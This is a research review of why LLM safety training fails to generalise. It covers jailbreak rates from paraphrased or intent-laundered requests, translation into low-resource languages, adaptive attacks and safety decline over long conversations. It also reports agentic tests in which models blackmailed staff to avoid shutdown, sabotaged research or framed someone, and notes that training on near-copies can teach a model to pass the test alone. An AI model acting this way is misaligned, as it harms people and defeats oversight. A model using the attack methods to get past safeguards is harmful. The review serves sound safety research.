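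Plain paraphrases succeeded against GPT-4o about 22 times per 1,000, less often than the varied questions. Against GPT-3.5, paraphrases succeeded more often than varied questions, at 264 versus 123 times per 1,000. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had seen the benchmark's requests in training. If so, the training carried over well to near copies and less well to questions a little further away. Results for the early 2024 version of GPT-4 are also consistent with this. In the physical harm category, paraphrases worked for one of the ten requests and varied questions worked for all ten, although ten requests are too few for a precise rate.

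Defences that depend on an attack looking strange also work poorly against natural wording. Three published defences cut the success rate of a leading optimised attack on GPT-3.5 from 93% to 4–11%, but cut that of the natural questions only from 95% to 82–88%.

Safety training still often failed in 2026 on harmful requests without openly alarming language. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote benchmark requests to remove such language while keeping the harmful aim, then tested them on ten models. The average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench, both widely used benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6% on AdvBench, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 1.0% to 74.0% on a third benchmark.

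A chatbot that had learned to refuse familiar harmful wording instead of harmful meaning would behave like this. But some of the rewrites also moved the request to an invented setting, so we can't attribute the whole increase to missing trigger words. GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the answers, so if it fails to recognize some kinds of practical harm, that would affect both steps.

Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the set, so they kept only 207. A model that refuses all 520 has therefore been tested on far fewer than 520 distinct requests.

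### A category of harm missing from training

A prompt can be unfamiliar in its subject as well as its wording. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) split PKU-SafeRLHF by type of harm, trained two pretrained models on cybercrime prompts, and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. They measured safety as the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag.

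Besides DPO and PPO, the training methods they compared included KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried ways of adapting to violence prompts for which they had no human preference labels. The simplest was to include the dataset's answers to these prompts in supervised fine-tuning. In pseudo-labelling, a stronger teacher model answers the violence prompts, and its answers serve as the preferred ones in training, while the dataset's original answers serve as the rejected ones.

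The table gives safety scores for OLMo 3 7B.

| Training | Cybercrime prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| GRPO, cybercrime data only | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO, cybercrime preferences only | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| KTO, cybercrime preferences only | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from both domains, then DPO on cybercrime | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from both domains, then KTO on cybercrime | 70.9% | 65.0% |
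| Fine-tuning on pseudo-labelled violence data | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| The same, then DPO on pseudo-labels | 74.5% | 63.1% |
| The same, then KTO on pseudo-labels | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| The same, then GRPO with a pseudo-labelled reward model | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The data from Karouzos and colleagues doesn't really support their conclusion that refusal of cybercrime does not transfer to violence. After GRPO on cybercrime data, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 43.9% on cybercrime, 5.5 points above its pretrained version, so it had learned very little refusal that could have transferred. The other model they trained, OLMo, did learn some refusal of cybercrime from KTO, and it then scored slightly higher on violence than on cybercrime.

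The pseudo-labelled models are better evidence about transfer, and their results suggest instead that refusal can transfer from one harm to another when the training answers are consistently safe. These models were trained on violence prompts alone and still scored 99.8% on cybercrime, which was now the missing category. The models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels probably learned so little because its comparisons record which of two answers is safer, and the safer one can still be harmful.

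The training method still matters, since adding DPO after pseudo-labelled fine-tuning undid much of the gain on OLMo, while KTO and GRPO preserved it. PPO barely changed OLMo's pretrained scores, whichever data it used. It's also unclear why pseudo-labelling helped safety so much. In a separate test on summaries, Karouzos and colleagues gave the teacher source-domain prompts as a control and found that most of the benefit came from using target-domain prompts. They didn't run that control for safety, so a good teacher's answers to the source-domain prompts about cybercrime might have worked just as well.

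The score is also flawed, because a model that refused every prompt would get 100%. Pseudo-labelling made the summaries much more uniform, so it may also make answers to harmless requests more uniform. The experiment covers only English, one direction of transfer and two fairly small models.

Outsiders can't repeat the test on a leading chatbot, since they don't know which harms its developer left out. But current models are still uneven across subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, 94.7% of the responses were harmless, compared with 96.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Illegal substances accounted for most of the difference. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, often in the name of reducing harm,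 and Anthropic grades such answers strictly.

With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the share of harmful responses fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, with no change to the model. A business that uses the same model with its own system prompt, or with none, may not get the same result.

### Other languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) identify the model as GPT-4 and put the share for high-resource languages below 15%. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found a smaller gap in more common languages. English safety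 training partly carried over to them, but the chatbots still gave more unsafe answers than in English.

Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get it. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe an open model from OpenAI that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe.

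Translation alone is a much less effective jailbreak against newer models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent single harmful requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded a 10% harmful response rate, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to 83.5% of Kiswahili requests from the same benchmark. English still had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

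Marx and Dunaiski tested only the 47 requests that passed a strict check of machine-translation quality, so their estimates are rough. In longer conversations, native speakers got harmful answers more often than automated translations did. Marx and Dunaiski cite this as one reason to think that translation quality limits how often attacks succeed, but much of the difference probably arose because the native speakers also adapted to the chatbot's replies. Human testers gained 15 points even in English, where there was nothing to translate.

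A small open model shows a similar remaining gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but gave 35 (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. The highest rate for any combination of language and prompt type was 24%, in Yoruba. That figure is based on six answers that a small classifier flagged and no Yoruba speaker checked.

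Anthropic's harmful-request results for Fable 5.1 cover seven major languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian), and the overall rate combines them. The results are good evidence that a current model can be safe well beyond English, but they give little information about Hausa or isiZulu. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined hidden states in open models for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the refusal signal they had in English. This is a measure of the models' internal states, and it can't be converted directly into a rate of harmful answers.

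Training on translated data doesn't always close the gap. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on translations of Anthropic's preference data reduced harmful answers when the training language was high-resource, but did little or nothing when it was low-resource. A model that barely understands a language may not learn much from preferences written in it. *MPO* (2025) tested models on 100 translated PKU-SafeRLHF examples and found that the reward margin between safe and unsafe answers was smaller in lower-resource languages.

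Safety training can also fail on prompts that mix languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which such prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 40% of the time. Both models are old, and the experiment used deliberately scrambled text. But Lemofouet and colleagues point out that switching between languages is an ordinary way of speaking in much of Africa, so a safety test that treats it purely as an attack misses many innocent users.

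One result seems to contradict all this, because training only on English text also made models less toxic in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then asked models to continue toxic openings in 17 languages. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

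The two sets of findings concern different tasks. To avoid toxic text, a model has to stop producing certain content. The researchers found that some of the same internal units respond to toxic concepts in many languages, so suppressing them in English also suppresses them in other languages. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise what the user wants, even if the answer would be polite, fluent and free of toxic words. The researchers note that refusal transfers less well. They also tested 17 languages that a commercial toxicity filter supports, which leaves out the rarest languages. Among the 17, toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and transfer was generally better for languages that the model represented similarly to English.

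### Unusual formats and encodings

The encoding tests described earlier are a clear example of mismatched generalization. Safety training can also fail on ordinary text when the prompt doesn't state the harmful aim.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both responded safely to every harmful request that the prompt stated outright, but less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments. The same training also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts with alarming words from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

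Requiring a particular answer format can also mislead testers. Lemofouet and colleagues review a study of 12 Indic languages in which requiring a fixed data format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks. A tester who counted only refusals would have thought the models had become safer.

Images are another format that text-based safety training may not cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on disallowed requests that combine text with images. The one decline, on hateful content, was not statistically significant.

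### What an attacker changes

All the rates above are averages over a set of prompts that somebody else chose. An attacker chooses the prompts, and can choose again after a refusal. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, a 63% chance in 1,000, and a 95% chance in 3,000. To hold an attacker with 1,000 tries to a 1% chance of success, the developer would need to reduce p to about one in 100,000. A failure rate that seems excellent for ordinary users can therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who automates the tries, unless something else limits their number.

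Real tries aren't independent, and some requests are much harder to get answered than others. In the rewording test, GPT-4o failed on an average of 3.6% of the varied questions, but for 11 of the 100 requests it didn't fail once in 1,000 questions. If every request had the same 3.6% failure rate, the chance of that happening for any given request would be practically zero. An attacker who needs one particular answer may be facing one of those 11 requests, while an attacker who would accept any of the 100 answers can pick the easiest.

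Changing the prompt also seems to help attackers more than repeating it. Addepalli and colleagues sent GPT-4o each original request 100 times, with some randomness in its answers, and only 3% of the requests succeeded at least once. When they tried 1,000 different paraphrases of each request, 67% did. The second test used ten times as many tries, but repeating the original requests 1,000 times would raise the 3% to only about 26%, even if every request had the same small chance of success on each independent try.

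Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success over 1,000 safe answers. The 89% figure for GPT-4o could therefore be too high. The finding that 68% of requests had ten or more successes is much more reliable, because a judge with that error rate would almost never make ten mistakes on one request.

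### Fixed and adaptive tests

Most published tests use a fixed set of attacks. This makes models easy to compare, but it measures resistance to existing prompts, and developers can train on those prompts or very similar ones. An adaptive attacker studies the model's refusals and tries something else, so they can usually find a better attack than any in the set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

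Fixed tests can also exaggerate progress between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the Astra system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. If the cyber figures come from prompts of this kind, some of the improvement comes from how OpenAI selected the test.

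OpenAI reduced the opposite bias, towards attacks that Astra had trained against, by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also ran adaptive attackers, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which is stronger evidence of generalisation than the fixed score because these attackers were also new to it and quite unlike those used in training. Even an 8.5% attack success rate would be high for a model facing repeated attacks with no other safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 26 attempts. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

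Anthropic's outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards switched on, so their results measure the model and safeguards together and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. A second firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

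Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working software exploits. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, and it found no jailbreak that worked across tasks. Four sessions produced a working exploit, but in each, a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could produce comparable results on their own.

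## What changes in long conversations and when the chatbot has tools?

Most of the tests described so far sent a chatbot one request and judged one answer. In a long conversation, the latest message can be ordinary while the earlier messages make the whole prompt unlike those in training. Tools can have a similar effect by adding emails, files and search results that the user never typed. They let the model take actions as well as write replies.

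### How ordinary messages make an unfamiliar prompt

A chatbot's parameters stay the same throughout a conversation, so if it tends to answer safely at message 3 and unsafely at message 300, the difference must come from the prompt.

Long conversations are hard to cover in training because there are so many possible ones. Suppose every user message belongs to one of 20 types. There are then 400 possible sequences of two messages and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. A developer with half a million prompts could include every two-message sequence many times over, but almost none of the ten-message ones. This usually doesn't matter, because the right answer depends only on the last message or two, but it does matter when something the user said much earlier changes the right answer. For example, someone might mention that they haven't slept for two nights and feel invincible, chat about music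 for an hour, and then ask for the best route for a 20-hour drive. A training set can include many sleepless users and many route questions but no conversation in which the two appear 100 messages apart.

In a long conversation, the chatbot has written much of the prompt. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so a shift in the chatbot's responses also shifts the prompts that follow. If the chatbot partly gives in to a request it should refuse at message 20, every later prompt includes that lapse. It may then keep giving in, just as a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it.

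A reward model scores one answer at a time, which adds another difficulty. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in chatbot conversations, warns that individually harmless replies can together form a pattern that reinforces a false belief. A labeller who read the whole conversation could mark down the fiftieth agreeable reply, but reading 50 exchanges to compare two answers takes far longer than reading one. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) adds that reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable answers, which can give false validation to someone thinking about suicide.

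### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages offer an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement gave no failure rates.

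Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis each week. It also used an automated grader to compare an updated GPT-5 with the August version on difficult test conversations.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, August version | Updated version |
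|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

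ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.15% of them is about a million people and 0.07% is about 490,000. But a random sample of 33,000 messages, the size of InstructGPT's reward-model set, would contain only about three with signs of psychosis or mania, and perhaps none of those would come from late in a long conversation.

The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows a real sign of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches every real case but also flags 0.1% of all other messages. About 10 of every 11 flagged messages would then be false alarms. A slightly stricter or looser classifier could change the estimate a lot.

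OpenAI also built a set of difficult long conversations from real-world scenarios, selecting ones especially likely to cause failures. It estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. The risk this implies depends on whether the figure applies to single answers or whole conversations. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 50 such difficult answers would have a 92% chance of containing at least one failure. If the figure applies to whole conversations, fewer than 5% of them would contain a failure. The standard is also partly a matter of judgement, since clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

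OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced two further changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge gradually, and it introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A separate model writes these notes in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

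| Test | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are probably relative improvements, and OpenAI gives no starting rates. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%.

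The summaries probably help by making an unfamiliar prompt more familiar. Training on short exchanges is unlikely to include a worrying remark from last week followed by an innocent-looking request today. A summary that states the worry next to the request is much closer to an ordinary safety example. But the summaries have to be accurate, because a wrong one could make ChatGPT suspicious of a user without reason. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

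In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, and assists or fails to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

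### Independent tests of long conversations

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how three open models respond when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply. For short conversations, they generated every branch of a tree in which each side had two possible messages at every turn. For long ones, they generated thousands of single paths up to the 51st reply.

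| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The earlier formula for repeated attacks assumed that each try has the same chance of success, but in these conversations the chance rose. GPT-OSS-20B's first reply to the medical request was unsafe 10% of the time, and its 51st was unsafe 72% of the time. An attacker who stays in one conversation may therefore do better than one who keeps starting new ones.

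As the conversations went on, the assistant's replies kept getting worse even though Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages safe, so harsher messages don't seem to explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the prompt and make further compliance more likely. They also point out that a message can look safe and still advance the harmful goal by referring back to earlier ones.

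Every long conversation in the experiment was also a long argument about the same harmful request, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. A useful control would be 50 exchanges about something harmless, followed by the harmful request. The experiment also used only two requests and one automated judge, so it can't show how common the decline is.

Safety can also decline in much shorter conversations. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. For models specialised in medicine, scores fell below 4.0 by the third turn. This decline may be another case of mismatched generalization.

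A chatbot's answers can get worse over a conversation even when nobody is attacking it. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used a model to play a child who asks repeated follow-up questions. Answers often got worse, even from models that scored well on single questions. Telling the model the child's age improved its first answers but didn't guarantee that later answers would be suitable.

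In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested conversations without sensitive subject matter. They gave 17 models questions from three clinical benchmarks, but presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. Models became worse at sticking to a correct answer, or to a decision not to answer, when the next turn suggested something wrong. The average loss was up to 30%, and some models lost 65%. Models that had at first declined to answer switched to wrong suggestions about as readily as to right ones. Some apparent failures of safety training in long conversations may therefore come from a general weakness in holding a position.

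### Conversations with people in distress

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so a Stanford-led team collected chat logs from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when these users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases. Most of the replies came from GPT-4o, and the participants had all reported harm, so the figure doesn't describe typical users or current models.

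Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used the logs to test newer models. They selected 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people, most about 20 messages long. They replayed each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, had the tested model write the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. They also ran versions that included more of the original conversation before the excerpt.

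When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. This comes closer to measuring the effect of length than the Salmani and Lewis test does, because the stretch being tested stays the same and the added messages are whatever the person had written before it. But the longer version can only use conversations with 350 earlier messages, while the baseline also includes moments near the start of a conversation, so part of the rise may come from comparing different conversations.

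A separate analysis controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. On average, another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that deepened a supposed relationship with the user by about 6 points, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. The extra messages had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm. Longer conversations seem to reduce how often the chatbot objects more than they increase how often it offers dangerous help.

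Newer models did much better than the original chatbots, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers picked these stretches of conversation for their bad original replies. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3%. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 25.0% in the original logs. Progress was also uneven, as Claude Opus 4.7 gave relationship-deepening replies at a rate of 27.0%, about twice the 13.6% rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

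Moore and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a conversation is a source of distribution shift. Another model wrote the earlier replies, so the model under test is continuing a conversation that might never have arisen with it. That makes the results a less reliable guide to conversations held entirely with one model. But this also happens in practice. When OpenAI moves a sensitive conversation to a safer model, that model has to continue from replies it didn't write.

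The subject of a conversation can affect a chatbot's safety behaviour regardless of the conversation's length. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations in which a distressed user has delusional beliefs with matched conversations in which the user is equally distressed but not delusional. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B identified the risk of self-harm and intervened in the conversation without delusions, but treated the same behaviour as meaningful when the user described it in delusional terms. A developer who trained a chatbot only on plain statements of distress would probably miss this failure, however long the training conversations were.

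### When the chatbot can act

A tool is a function that a model can call, such as one that reads a mailbox or runs code. The prompt describes the available tools, the model writes a call in a set format, and other software runs the call and adds the result to the prompt. A model that works through a task this way, over many steps and with little supervision, is called an agent.

An agent's prompt looks very different from a chat about a dangerous subject. It may contain long system instructions, a goal, a list of tools and dozens of other people's emails, but no harmful request. The model's mistake may be an action nobody requested, so training it to refuse bad requests doesn't obviously apply.

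In 2025 Anthropic published a set of staged tests with this kind of prompt. In the best-known test, an agent with access to a company's email learns that staff plan to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The people and companies were fictional, and *Agentic misalignment* said that Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

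Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause at Anthropic. They began with three hypotheses:

1. Safety training was accidentally rewarding the misconduct.
2. Something in the rest of training, such as the training for coding and other abilities, was generalising badly.
3. Safety training had a gap. Claude hadn't learned how to behave in these situations and fell back on its pretraining prior.

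They now think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, with no agentic tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting.

Several experiments support this view. The researchers ran a smaller version of Anthropic's safety training on a small model, and the misconduct rate fell only slightly before levelling off. If safety training had been rewarding the misconduct, the rate should have risen. Better safety data lowered the rate, and so did changing only what the model read before safety training. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

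In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it in the usual way, with an AI that turns on people. Safety training attaches good behaviour to a character called Claude, and a different name weakens that connection. The name can't be the whole explanation, because the model still misbehaved at a high rate when the AI was called Claude.

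The evidence against accidental rewards as the cause is stronger than the evidence against bad generalisation from other training. The reinforcement learning in these experiments used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show what training for coding or other abilities would do. The remedy's success doesn't prove the cause either, because stories about AI behaving well might counteract bad habits from any source. Still, a gap in the safety training explains why models that behaved well in chat did so badly here, and it fits what Anthropic knows about its own data.

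### What reduced the misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix this by training on the missing kind of prompt. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. They sampled answers, kept the ones in which the AI behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows the model's average misconduct rate over three staged tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

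| Training data added | Approximate size | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with well-behaved answers | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with answers that also explain their reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chat advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour, with prompts very similar to those in the test, reduced misconduct by less than a third. To get better training answers, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model was writing, such as telling it to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to answer that way without them. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead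 of just ignoring the opportunity to misbehave.

The researchers also tried choosing the training answers with Anthropic's reward model, which it calls a preference model. This worked even less well than the simple filter for good behaviour. They attributed the result to the preference model's poor calibration on such dilemmas. Adding agentic prompts to the policy's training set would therefore not have been enough, because the model scoring the answers was also weak on them.

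The most surprising result came from the advice data, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude what to do, so Claude never has to act. One user designs security for a power grid and wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Although the data contains no blackmail and no threat to shut Claude down, 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

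Claude drafted each prompt from a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. It then revised the prompt, wrote an answer and rewrote that answer with the relevant section in view. The final rewrite mattered much more than the prompt revision. Without the rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Without the prompt revision, it was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure's rate. Measuring only whether the prompts covered the right subjects would therefore not have shown which dataset was effective.

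In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the pretraining prior directly. Before any chat training, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is for blackmail alone, in a model with much less safety training, so it isn't comparable with the 22% in the table. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. More text helped, with no sign of levelling off at 350 million tokens. They don't know which features of the stories made the difference, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

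They then checked whether later training would undo the benefit. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a small model for harmlessness, three of which had already been trained on the documents. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterward.

The last experiment tests the effect of format most directly. In most of Anthropic's existing safety environments, the user's message contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, and the system prompt was brief or absent. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts but left the user's message unchanged. The model never needed the tools. It still improved faster on the staged tests when these environments were mixed into training, by a small but significant margin.

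The likely reason is that good behaviour had become partly tied to the look of a plain chat. If every safety example lacks tools, the examples fit "behave well" and "behave well when there are no tools" equally well, the same problem as with harmful meaning and harmful wording earlier. Adding unused tools to the examples is an easy way to break that link. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

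### Why passing the test was weak evidence

Training on near-copies of the staged tests eventually removed almost all the misconduct from those tests, but it did not improve behaviour on a separate automated assessment that covers many other situations. Similarly, after Anthropic trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on near-copies.

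A model can pass either because it learned to behave well in general or because it learned what to do in this particular kind of story. As an invented example, suppose the two are equally likely before the test, and a generally well-behaved model passes 99% of the time. If the model was trained on near-copies of the test, having learned only the narrow lesson might still let it pass 95% of the time, so a pass would raise the probability of general good behaviour from 50% to just 51%. If it was trained only on advice, a narrow lesson about giving advice might let it pass 20% of the time, and a pass would raise the probability to 83%. The same score can therefore be much stronger evidence of general good behaviour when the training looked nothing like the test.

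Anthropic had used the blackmail test as a sign of a much broader problem. Training on near-copies of the test could also teach a model to pass it while the problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues accept this kind of training for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test and the problem are nearly the same. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the near-copies.

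Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Near-copies can't explain the later models' scores, but the test is now famous, and text about it may be in their pretraining data. The experiments avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining finished before Anthropic published the test, so their results are easier to interpret than a newer model's perfect score.

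The advice-trained model did best on the broader assessment, which is better evidence that its good behaviour generalises. But that assessment covers a finite list of situations, many of them staged, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in scenarios they didn't test. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models inside one company's training pipeline, and warn that other laboratories may get different results.

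### Newer models in new scenarios

One way to test whether the improvement was general is to invent new situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had an automated auditor search for failures in simulated workplaces. They read the transcripts, then ran each model 20 times in the scenarios they had found. They didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

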